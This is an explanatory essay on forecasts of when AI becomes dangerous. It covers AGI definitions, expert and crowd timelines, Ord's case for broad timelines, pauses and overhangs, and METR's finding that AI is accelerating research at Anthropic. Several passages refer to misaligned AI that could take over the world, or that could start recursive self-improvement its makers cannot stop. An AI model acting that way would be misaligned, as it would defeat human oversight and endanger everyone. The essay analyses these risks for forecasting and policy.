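# When AI might become dangerous: how uncertain the date is, what could slow progress, and whether a slowdown would come in time

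## What AI timeline forecasts say and which threshold they refer to

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Company heads, academics and professional forecasters publish them, with dates ranging from next year to the end of the century. Many of these people also fear that sufficiently capable AI could cause a catastrophe its makers cannot stop. Some want a deliberate slowdown in AI progress so that safety research and governments can catch up. Timing matters because a slowdown has serious drawbacks and may not last long. It is unclear whether anyone could time one to help if nobody knows to within decades when AI will become dangerous.

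The lack of a date is no reason to dismiss a warning about AI. The physicist Leo Szilard warned the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939, but he could not have predicted that the first one would be ready to test in six years. This example, from *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doesn't show that the warning about AI is right.

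The AI in question is built on deep learning, which trains a large network of simple calculations with billions of adjustable settings. Developers give the network examples, such as text with the next word hidden, measure the error in its answers, and adjust the settings slightly to reduce that error. After enough rounds, the network can do things nobody wrote rules for.

Three inputs drive AI progress: computing power (or compute), data and better algorithms. Compute depends on the number of chips, their speed and how long they run. Data includes human writing and, more recently, the system's own attempts at problems whose answers a computer can check. Better algorithms get the same result from less computation. Forecasters often combine compute and algorithms into one measure, "effective compute", which the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses throughout. If a lab quadruples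 its computing power and also finds a method that needs half the computation, its effective compute grows eightfold. AI can now also help find better algorithms. Researchers call it recursive self-improvement when AI builds better AI, which then speeds up the next round.

### The events that forecasters date

Most forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely defined as AI that can do most of the mental work people do. Scoring a forecast requires a more precise definition. For a survey in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) set the threshold at a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of human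 labour.

Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, uses a four-part definition of AGI that includes robotic skill. In 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, Benjamin Todd considers this definition too strict because robotics lags behind, and too loose because an AI could meet it without being able to do most remote jobs or help automate scientific research.

Some forecasters avoid the word AGI and instead estimate when AI could automate remote work. They often ask when AI could replace 99% of the jobs that people now do entirely online.

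The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, uses two narrower milestones. The first, Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), covers only AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the point when a lab would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. The second, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), is AI that beats top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. The gap between the two might be short, since a lab could use a SAR to help build TED-AI. But in the AI Futures Project's simulations, progress from SAR to superintelligence sometimes takes months and sometimes stalls until more compute is available.

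Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, forecasts when AI will reach a threshold closer to the point of danger. In his 2026 essay for Forethought, *Broad Timelines*, Ord defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned (if it pursued goals its makers did not intend) and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. In Wiblin's interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord calls this point "the deadline for alignment". Convergence Analysis, in *Timelines to Transformative AI*, instead uses "transformative AI" to mean AI capable of changing society as much as the industrial or agricultural revolution did.

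Whether a slowdown would come in time depends on when AI reaches the risk threshold, the level of capability at which it could cause a catastrophe its makers cannot stop. AI needs to meet only the first half of Ord's definition to reach this threshold, so it could do so before science visibly speeds up. It could also reach the threshold inside a lab, before any job disappears. The catastrophe might not be obvious when it begins. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, from the later moment when AI is visibly in charge.

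When people mix up these events, they can seem to disagree about the future even though they expect the same thing. Suppose Ana and Ben both expect a lab to build an AI in 2029 that could do any remote job, and most employers to be using it by 2036. A journalist asks them when AI will automate remote work. Ana answers 2029 because she takes "automate" to mean that an AI could do the work, and Ben answers 2036 because he takes it to mean that most employers use one.

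In 2023 the research group AI Impacts ran the largest survey of AI researchers, with 2,778 respondents. Their combined answers gave an even chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. The gap is surprising because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, as 80,000 Hours points out, and respondents had been told in both cases to consider feasibility, not adoption. Convergence Analysis suspects that some respondents took "full automation of labour", the term for automating every occupation, to mean actual use. That may be so, but a 69-year gap from such a small change of wording is also a reason to doubt that the respondents had settled views.

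The table lists some prominent forecast dates and the event each one refers to. Each date is a median, meaning the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened by then.

| Event | Forecaster | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| General AI, four-part definition | Metaculus users, mid-2026 | November 2030 |
| AGI, by the Forecasting Research Institute's definition | Expert panel, spring 2026 | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
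| Every task done better and more cheaply | AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 |
| Every occupation done better and more cheaply | AI researchers, 2023 | 2116 |
| Full automation of remote work | Ege Erdil, as cited by Ord | 2045 |
| TED-AI | Daniel Kokotajlo, as cited by Ord | 2030 |
| Transformative AI | Ord, 2026 | 2038 |

Ord disagrees with people who think AGI is too vague a term to be useful. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain, and superintelligence to the air above it. From the plain, hikers can see that their route goes through the cloud and comes out above it, so they rope themselves together for the stretch with poor visibility and pack cameras for the view from the top. As they climb, visibility falls gradually, and nobody can say at which step they entered the cloud. The idea of the cloud helped them prepare from a distance, but it serves them badly once they are in the haze. Ord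 thinks it is already debatable whether current systems are AGI.

Preparing for dangerous AI is useful even if we don't know when it will arrive. That uncertainty makes it harder to rely on a plan to stop development just before AI becomes dangerous, because we may not be able to tell when that point is close.

### Reading a forecast

A single year leaves out most of what a forecaster believes. Ord illustrates this with the TED-AI forecast that Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, held before the sharp revisions of late 2026. The most likely single year (the mode) was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that TED-AI would exist by then. The median was 2030. The 80% interval ran from 2027, when the chance that TED-AI would already exist reached 10%, to some time after 2050, when it reached 90%.

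The shape is typical. AI cannot arrive earlier than today, but it can arrive very late, so the curve rises quickly and then trails off to the right. Statisticians call this right skew. It pulls the median later than the mode and puts the far end of the interval much later than either. In August 2026 three colleagues published dates for an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading lab would sooner dismiss its human programmers than give up AI for coding. According to Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, their views were as follows:

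| Author | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These three forecasters build the same model together and share their evidence. Their early dates fall within five months of each other, but their late dates span forty years.

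Skewed forecasts can also lead people to talk past one another. Someone worried about catastrophe says AI could transform the world within a few years, and a sceptic replies that 10 to 20 years is more likely. Ord accepts both statements and compares the speakers to people touching different parts of the same elephant.

Another way to write down a forecast is year by year. The yearly hazard is the chance that AI crosses the threshold in a given year if it has not done so before. Write *h*₁ for the hazard in the first year, *h*₂ for the second, and so on. The chance of getting through *n* years without a crossing is then

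(1 − *h*₁) × (1 − *h*₂) × … × (1 − *h*ₙ).

If the hazards in three successive years are 10%, 20% and 25%, the chance of no crossing is 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.54, so the chance of a crossing is 46%. Adding the hazards would give 55%, which is too high because the later hazards apply only if no crossing occurred in the earlier years.

The formula also shows how ignorance alone can produce skew. Suppose a forecaster sees no reason to favour any year and sets the hazard at 10% for all of them. The first year is then the most likely, because the event can happen in a later year only if it hasn't happened already. But the cumulative probability doesn't reach 50% until year seven, or 90% until year 22.

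The expert panel's median of 2050 applies only if AGI comes before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Half of 80% is 40%, so the panel's chance of AGI by 2050 is closer to 40% than to 50%. This estimate is rough because it multiplies the medians of two separate questions. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be later than when AGI arrives.

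### How the dates moved

In 2016, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. In 2022 the date was 2060, and in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, it was 2047. Convergence Analysis notes that a survey from 2012 and 2013 had already produced a date of 2040. Formal models disagreed even more. In a review by the research group Epoch AI, a model based on estimates of the computation in a human brain had a median of 2052, while one that took the outside view had a median after 2100.

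Metaculus' estimate for general AI fell the most sharply, from about 50 years away to about 5 over five years. In early 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of 2030, with the middle half of the probability between 2026 and 2038. The definition has the flaws that Todd described, and a crowd's average can shift because different people join. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) avoids the second problem by following individuals who forecast more than once. In 2023 and 2024, most moved their dates earlier. Most of those who revised in 2025 moved them later, and everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. The group is small and its definitions match only loosely, but the revisions suggest that forecasters really did shorten their timelines, though not steadily.

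Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wrote in her newsletter *Rising Tide* (2025) that the meanings of "short" and "long" timelines had shifted. Before ChatGPT, people with "short" timelines thought there was a real chance of extremely advanced AI within 10 or 20 years, so preparations should start. People with "long" timelines saw no sign that it would arrive within 30 years. By 2025, many people who still called their timelines long meant 10 to 20 years.

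That is truer of people close to the AI industry than of everyone else. One reader of Toner's essay replied that a roomful of computational physicists had recently laughed at the idea of AI taking their jobs soon. The expert panel's date of 2050 is also well over 20 years away. In contrast, Lifland and colleagues forecast in November 2026 that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress.

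### Slowdown, pause and pacing

Much of the forecasting includes that "if". Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead also made their August dates conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, so the dates would not apply if development slowed. A pause would halt some or all development for a time. Pacing would limit the rate of development so that safety work can keep up. In Wiblin's interview, Ord says he prefers a moratorium to a pause because a pause implies an automatic restart, whereas a moratorium stays in force until society decides there is a compelling case for lifting it.

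All of these are attempts to lower the yearly hazard. Suppose that, in the earlier example, a pause cuts the second year's hazard from 20% to zero and leaves the third year's at 25%. The chance of a crossing within three years falls from 46% to about 33%. But chips, data and ideas can build up during a pause and allow faster progress once it ends, which researchers call an overhang. If the overhang raised the third year's hazard to 40%, the three-year chance would return to 46%, and the pause would only have delayed some crossings by a year.

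## The case for a forecast that spans decades

Whether a pause prevents a catastrophe or only postpones it depends partly on which years are dangerous, and forecasters' answers differ by decades. In a March 2026 essay for Forethought, Toby Ord argues that almost everyone should hold a broad timeline, a forecast that spreads its probability over decades, rather than choose between "short" and "long" ones.

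The argument starts from disagreement among experts. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly exist by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, had a median estimate of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Anyone who puts nearly all their probability on the next few years has to be nearly sure that people like Erdil are wrong. Ord finds that hard to justify, because when two equally good judges disagree, each proves closer to the truth about half the time. The forecasters also come from different fields, with evidence and rules of thumb that no single person is well placed to judge.

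Ord adds that many of these forecasters are very unsure themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo has a reputation for short timelines, but even the TED-AI forecast that Ord quotes had an 80% interval stretching past 2050. Ord also divides that forecast by US presidential term:

| When TED-AI arrives | Kokotajlo's probability, early 2026 |
|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% |
| Next term, to January 2033 | 35% |
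| The term after that, to January 2037 | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

A government that prepared only for the most likely presidential term would ignore 65% of the probability. Ord imagines a policymaker concluding that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen, since it could be next year or six presidential terms away. Ord thinks that is a much better summary than "four years", though it understates how much information the forecast contains. Forecasts for superintelligence are even wider. One reader of the essay pointed out that Kokotajlo's 80% interval ended in 2195 and Eli Lifland's in 2165.

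Ord's own forecast for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. Ord also gives about a 20% chance that it arrives in the next five years, before 2031. That leaves about 30% for the period from then to 2038, 40% for roughly the next nine decades, and 10% for after that.

Since Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's forecast has changed. On 2 April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The change came partly from new measurements and partly from Kokotajlo's judgement about how long a task an AI must handle, with 80% reliability, to count as an Automated Coder. Impressed by a new model, Kokotajlo lowered that requirement from three years of human work to one. Nobody can yet measure the right number, so a forecast that depends on it should cover a wide range of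 dates. By November, after faster progress than they had expected, Lifland and colleagues all thought a SAR likely in 2027.

### How disagreement widens a forecast

If each forecaster gives a probability for every date, we can average those probabilities date by date. The result is called a mixture. Let *F*₁(*t*) and *F*₂(*t*) be the chances that two forecasters give to the event happening by year *t*, and let *w* be the weight on the first forecaster. The mixture is then

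*F*(*t*) = *w* × *F*₁(*t*) + (1 − *w*) × *F*₂(*t*).

Suppose Carla's 80% interval runs from 2027 to 2035 and Dev's from 2038 to 2047. Both are fairly confident, and their intervals don't overlap. With equal weights, the mixture looks like this:

| By the end of | Carla | Dev | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 0% | 5% |
| 2028 | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| 2030 | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| 2035 | 90% | 0% | 45% |
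| 2037 | 95% | 5% | 50% |
| 2038 | 96% | 10% | 53% |
| 2042 | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| 2045 | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| 2047 | 100% | 90% | 95% |

The mixture's 80% interval spans 17 years, from 2028 to 2045, and is about twice as wide as Carla's or Dev's. Its median is 2037, but both of them consider that year unlikely, so it would be a poor date to plan around.

The variance (the square of the standard deviation) shows how much of the width comes from disagreement. In an equal mixture,

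total variance = average variance within the forecasts + variance between their means.

If two forecasts each have a standard deviation of 4 years and their means are 12 years apart, the average variance within them is 16. Each mean is 6 years from the midpoint, so the variance between them is 36. The total variance is 52, which gives a standard deviation of just over 7 years. More than two-thirds of the variance comes from disagreement between the forecasts.

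Real forecasts overlap more than Carla's and Dev's. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Erdil and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra all estimated when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their curves had the same skewed shape and overlapped a lot. Ord thinks a mixture of the three would be a reasonable forecast. By the time of Ord's essay, Kokotajlo had moved his forecast later and Erdil had moved his earlier.

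We can also average Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast with Ord's. Kokotajlo gave a 24% chance that the threshold would be reached after January 2037, when the second presidential term after the current one ends. Ord's median is 2038, which implies a chance of more than 50%. The average is at least 37%, though this is only rough because the two forecasts are for different events.

### What surveys and crowds expect

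A handful of well-known forecasters might disagree more than the field as a whole. Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and in 2023 they approached people who had recently published in one of six leading venues. Each respondent gave three years for a milestone, each with a probability, such as 10% by 2032, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100. Analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). Both steps require judgement. For example, if five people give chances of 5%, 10%, 20%, 60% and 90% for the same year, the average is 37% but the middle answer is 20%.

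Individual answers vary so widely that, according to *2022 AI expert survey results*, for almost any combination of date and probability, at least one respondent roughly agreed. Ord notes that the 80% intervals of the combined forecasts begin within years and end centuries away. The expected wait also shrank by about 30% between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

These surveys support Ord's argument less than the spread in their answers suggests. His argument depends on disagreement among people who have thought hard about the question, but careless answers also produce disagreement. The 69-year gap between the dates for "tasks" and "occupations" may come from careless answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that such surveys may attract researchers who are unusually optimistic about their field.

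Earlier forecasts also spanned decades. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by Müller and Bostrom (2016), respondents typically gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. When Epoch AI compared the leading estimates in 2023, each had an 80% interval at least 50 years wide.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of spring 2026 is better evidence, because it is recent and everyone answered the same precisely worded question. The median expert thought that if AGI came before 2100, there was a 25% chance of it by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't come this century, the chances are roughly 20% by 2039, 60% by 2065 and 80% by 2100. The 80% interval therefore ends after 2100. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, gave a median of 2047, compared with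 the experts' 2050.

On Metaculus, about 1,900 people have forecast the date of the first general AI system. Their combined estimate moved from 4 April 2030 in early 2025 to October 2033 in October 2025, then back to 15 April 2030 in late 2026. It had earlier moved much further, from mid-2057 to October 2031 within a year, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*.

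Metaculus's forecast range has been more stable than its median. In early 2025, the middle half of the forecast ran from 2026 to 2038. Since then, the median has shifted later by more than three years and back again, but it has stayed within that range. Someone who had planned for the whole range would have had little reason to change plans.

### How well forecasts of AI progress have held up

A wide interval can still miss the actual date. Forecasters call 80% intervals well calibrated if, over many questions, the outcome falls inside about 80% of them. Nobody can score forecasts of AGI this way yet, so researchers check predictions about nearer events.

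Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. But both groups forecast AI poorly. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models did much better than expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and that superforecasters underestimated them most.

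Most forecasters continued to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results up to October 2026. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Todd had predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Those predictions were more optimistic than most, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate progress, and only slightly. Events they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

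Some forecasters did expect fast progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a quarter of superforecasters predicted that AI would score at least 60% by 2030 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. Even that now looks cautious, because Todd reports that AI had reached 53% on the test by the end of 2025.

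The biggest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI agents, to the Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave an 81% chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave 30%.

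Most of this evidence is about where people centred their forecasts, so we can learn little from it about whether their intervals were wide enough. Todd reports intervals for five formal forecasts and counts three where the outcome fell inside the interval and two that were much too slow. Five forecasts are too few to settle much, and the misses on different tests aren't independent, because one mistake about the overall speed of AI progress would produce all of them.

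According to Todd's explanation of the error, it was unclear in early 2025 whether a recent acceleration would last or progress would return to its older, slower trend. Todd often picked a number halfway between the two, and then the faster trend continued. Like Carla and Dev's median, the halfway number matched neither possibility. A mixture that gave each trend its own weight would have shown that the eventual result was quite likely.

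I would not carry the whole of this error over to forecasts of transformative AI.

Todd and most other forecasters also expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. Forecasts of test scores predicted much slower progress than occurred, but forecasts of wider change have been more accurate so far.

### Starting from how long people have tried

Another approach sets aside almost everything specific to AI. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky describes a report in which the researcher Tom Davidson imagines someone who goes into isolation on the day people begin investing in AI. Each year this person learns how long people have been trying, how much they have invested and whether they have succeeded. Davidson asks what the person should have predicted in 2021.

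The method builds on an old puzzle about the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. The simplest answer is Laplace's rule of succession. After *n* failures in a row, it gives the next attempt a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success. The chance of at least one success in the next *m* attempts is

*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1).

If AI research began in 1956 and each year counts as one attempt, there had been 65 failures by 2021. The chance of success by 2036 is then 15/81, or about 19%. This estimate is generous because it assumes a one-in-two chance of success in the first year. Assuming a chance of one in 300 instead gives about 4%. Effort can also be measured in researchers' time or computing power rather than years. Both have grown quickly, so the coming decades will contain a large share of all the effort ever made.

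Davidson's best guesses were an 8% chance by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100 (with a range of 5% to 35%). Karnofsky's estimates were higher, at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Karnofsky used Davidson's figures to decide how strong the more specific evidence had to be, and concluded that it didn't have to be extraordinary because the figures were not tiny.

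Laplace's rule produces very long tails, because each year of failure lowers the chance of success in the next. Given 70 failed years by 2026, it puts the chance of success at 10% within 8 years, 50% within 71 and 90% within 639. The forecast also depends on which history we use. The starting chance could be below one in 1,000 if we ask how likely any given century is to be the most important one. Extending the long-run acceleration of economic growth instead gives explosive growth between 2043 and 2065.

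The person in isolation also wouldn't know about AI's recent results in mathematics. Ignoring such details made more sense in 2021 than it does now. The method is still a reason to keep some probability on very late dates, in case the current approach to AI stalls and nobody finds another for a long time.

### Whose forecasts should count

Ord's argument is strongest if the people who disagree are about equally good judges. If they aren't, a mixture should weight them differently. With Dev's weight cut to 10%, the mixture's 80% interval ends around 2039 and shrinks from 17 years to about 11, which is still longer than Carla's 8.

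Recent results are a reason to give more weight to people who expected fast progress. 80,000 Hours notes that company leaders know most about the next generation of systems and have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though it expects them to be too optimistic by perhaps a few years. But 18 months is a short record on which to judge a forecast that runs to 2100, because someone who always predicts rapid progress will be right during any fast period, whether or not they are good at forecasting.

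Averaging forecasts can also be wrong when people hold different evidence. Suppose two forecasters begin with even odds on whether AI will arrive early or late. Each then finds separate evidence that is four times as likely if AI will arrive early, so each moves to 80%. Their average is 80%, but someone with both pieces of evidence would have odds of 16 to 1, or about 94%. If the two pieces of evidence pointed in opposite directions, they would cancel out and leave even odds, which is what averaging gives.

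AI forecasters share much of their evidence and read one another's forecasts, so their views are far from independent. One commenter on Ord's essay gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five. Adjusting for other experts' views made this forecast only a little wider and later. The commenter usually publishes numbers close to the unadjusted ones, so that people who average forecasts don't count the same opinions repeatedly.

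Some of the disagreement arises only because forecasts define the milestone differently. Amodei's "country of geniuses" could exist for years before AI had automated all remote work. Forecasts also assume different conditions. The AI Futures Project assumes no deliberate slowdown, while Metaculus users consider how government policy might change the date. Treating these forecasts as answers to the same question exaggerates how much they disagree. But people still disagree when they do answer the same question, as three authors at the AI Futures Project did in August 2026.

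Surveys can blur definitions in less obvious ways. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict how other panellists would judge AI progress in 2030, and first presented the answers as if they were the chances of each outcome. The institute revised its report after readers objected, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

Ord's threshold is not precise either. A commenter objected that AI could become able to take over the world, make half of all people unemployable and double the rate of technological progress at quite different times, and that each of these milestones is vague. Ord agreed, but knew of no sharper definition that would serve the same purpose of estimating the deadline for solving alignment or pausing AI. If forecasters instead predicted a measurable event, such as the automation of 99% of remote jobs, they would still have to work out how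 it relates to that deadline. They could also focus too much on the last 1% of jobs, which people might keep for legal or personal reasons.

### Acting on a wide forecast

Ord argues that even an interval of 3 to 100 years rules out some plans. He gives the example of a mayor who hears from experts that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. It will probably stay quiet, but the mayor can't act as though that were certain.

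A wide forecast can also help people judge slow projects. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect. With a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives first, the book keeps about 80% of its value. Ord once thought it was too late to write another book, but now thinks that was probably a mistake.

The commenter who expected automated AI research within about five years accepted much of Ord's argument but replied that most people should still do work aimed at short timelines. If AI arrives soon, less will have changed, so it is easier to design work that fits the situation. The commenter also thinks an early arrival would be more dangerous, so good work could prevent more harm. And work aimed at the next few years usually remains useful if AI takes longer, whereas long-term work is less useful if AI arrives early. Ord agrees that safety work is more neglected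 now than it will be later, which raises the value of doing it early.

How much this matters depends on how likely the threshold is to be less than five years away. One project might help only if it is that close, and another only if it is further off. At Ord's 20%, the first project is the better choice only if it would do more than four times as much good as the second when each helps. At 50%, it would only have to do slightly more.

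## The case that the threshold is likely within a few years

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project now think the dangerous period will probably start in 2027. On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would likely arrive that year without a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) would arrive before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected a SAR soonest, gave only a 50% chance of one before 2029.

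A SAR might not be able to cause a catastrophe itself, but a lab would use it to build its successors. The forecasters think companies are not on track to align a SAR, and that recursive self-improvement with a misaligned one would leave people in an extremely bad position. They also think China could probably steal the recipe for training one. If they are right, the risk threshold is not far beyond SAR.

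### METR's measurements at Anthropic

The main reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

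METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

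The result depends partly on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the data from released models alone could also be explained by a single jump in progress with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. That explanation doesn't fit the data once the unreleased models are included.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR guesses that most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, comes from AI helping with the research, but thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. One such factor may be reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three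 of four measures of capability and attributed it to these models. A better training method, such as the one behind reasoning models, can speed up progress even if people do all the research.

METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

### From a doubling to a 1.7-fold speed-up

Lifland and colleagues estimate that METR's findings imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Simple arithmetic gives about the same number. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the change on a multiplicative scale, AI's contribution is

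2^0.8 ≈ 1.74.

Taking the measured 1.9 and keeping 80% of the amount above 1 gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72. This result is much too uncertain to justify two decimal places. Even if the 80% is exactly right, the multiplicative method gives anything from 1.2 to 2.4 when applied to METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3.

AI must be speeding up individual researchers by far more than 1.7 times to have this effect. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how large the individual speedup would have to be for progress to double. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

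In this calculation, AI speeds up only the algorithms, not the growth in training compute. If better algorithms used to supply half of the growth in effective compute, they would have to improve three times as fast to double that growth. If they supplied two-thirds, 2.5 times as fast would be enough. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

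Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour *L* and experiment compute *C* are about equally important, so that

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √*L* × √*C*.

If *C* stays on its old path, doubling the speed requires four times as much labour, and tripling it requires nine times as much. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labour has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's final estimate is that AI now multiplies researchers' labour by about 10, though it could be substantially more or less. This would be like giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside the company. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because people in large teams get in one another's way.

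In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put the speed-up at about 12 times. The match with Cotra's estimate is striking, but both numbers are rough.

### Six ways to date a SAR

Lifland and colleagues used five simple methods and one full simulation to turn this evidence into dates.

They began with research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. They assumed that AI progress would continue at its recent pace without accelerating further, and worked out when AI's taste would be good enough for a SAR. The result was July or September 2027, depending on whether they accounted for uncertainty in the inputs.

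Another method uses labour uplift, the factor by which researchers say AI speeds up their work. If uplift keeps growing exponentially, a SAR arrives in mid-2028. The authors think this date could be too late, partly because the method doesn't account for automation speeding up later progress. It could also be too early, because researchers may exaggerate how much AI helps them.

Anthropic has published a graph showing how the share of its research tasks at each level of automation has changed. If those trends continue, a SAR would arrive in late 2027. Todd did a similar extrapolation, which Mowshowitz quotes, and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and could be close to automating all of it by the end of that year.

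Another projection uses the extra uplift that comes with each additional point on the capabilities index. That uplift has been growing, and if the growth continues in a straight line and the researchers' own reports are accurate, a SAR arrives in December 2027. If AI instead gave no meaningful help a year ago, all of the speed-up must have happened since then, so the trend is steeper and a SAR arrives in July 2027.

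Tom Davidson's toy model predicts superintelligence in about a year, which would put a SAR in 2027. It assumes a "software-only singularity", in which better software keeps accelerating AI progress without more chips.

The last method uses the AI Futures Model, which simulates many possible futures. The authors kept only the simulations that matched METR's findings. Among those where AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026, the median date for a SAR was February 2027. In a typical simulation from this group, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. Unlike the research-taste method, the model also allows automation to speed up later progress. When the authors also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the dates moved later because this implied slower growth between May and November than most of the simulations had.

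Five of the six methods give 2027, but they share much of their evidence. Several depend on measurements or opinions from Anthropic, so a single error there could move most of the dates together.

### One extrapolation in numbers

In August, Lifland and colleagues published a simpler calculation of when an Automated Coder will arrive. It uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programming. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they tracked the gain above 1 and assumed that it doubles at regular intervals. If today's uplift is *U*₀, the uplift needed is *U*₁ and the doubling time is *d*, the wait is

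*d* × log₂[(*U*₁ − 1) / (*U*₀ − 1)].

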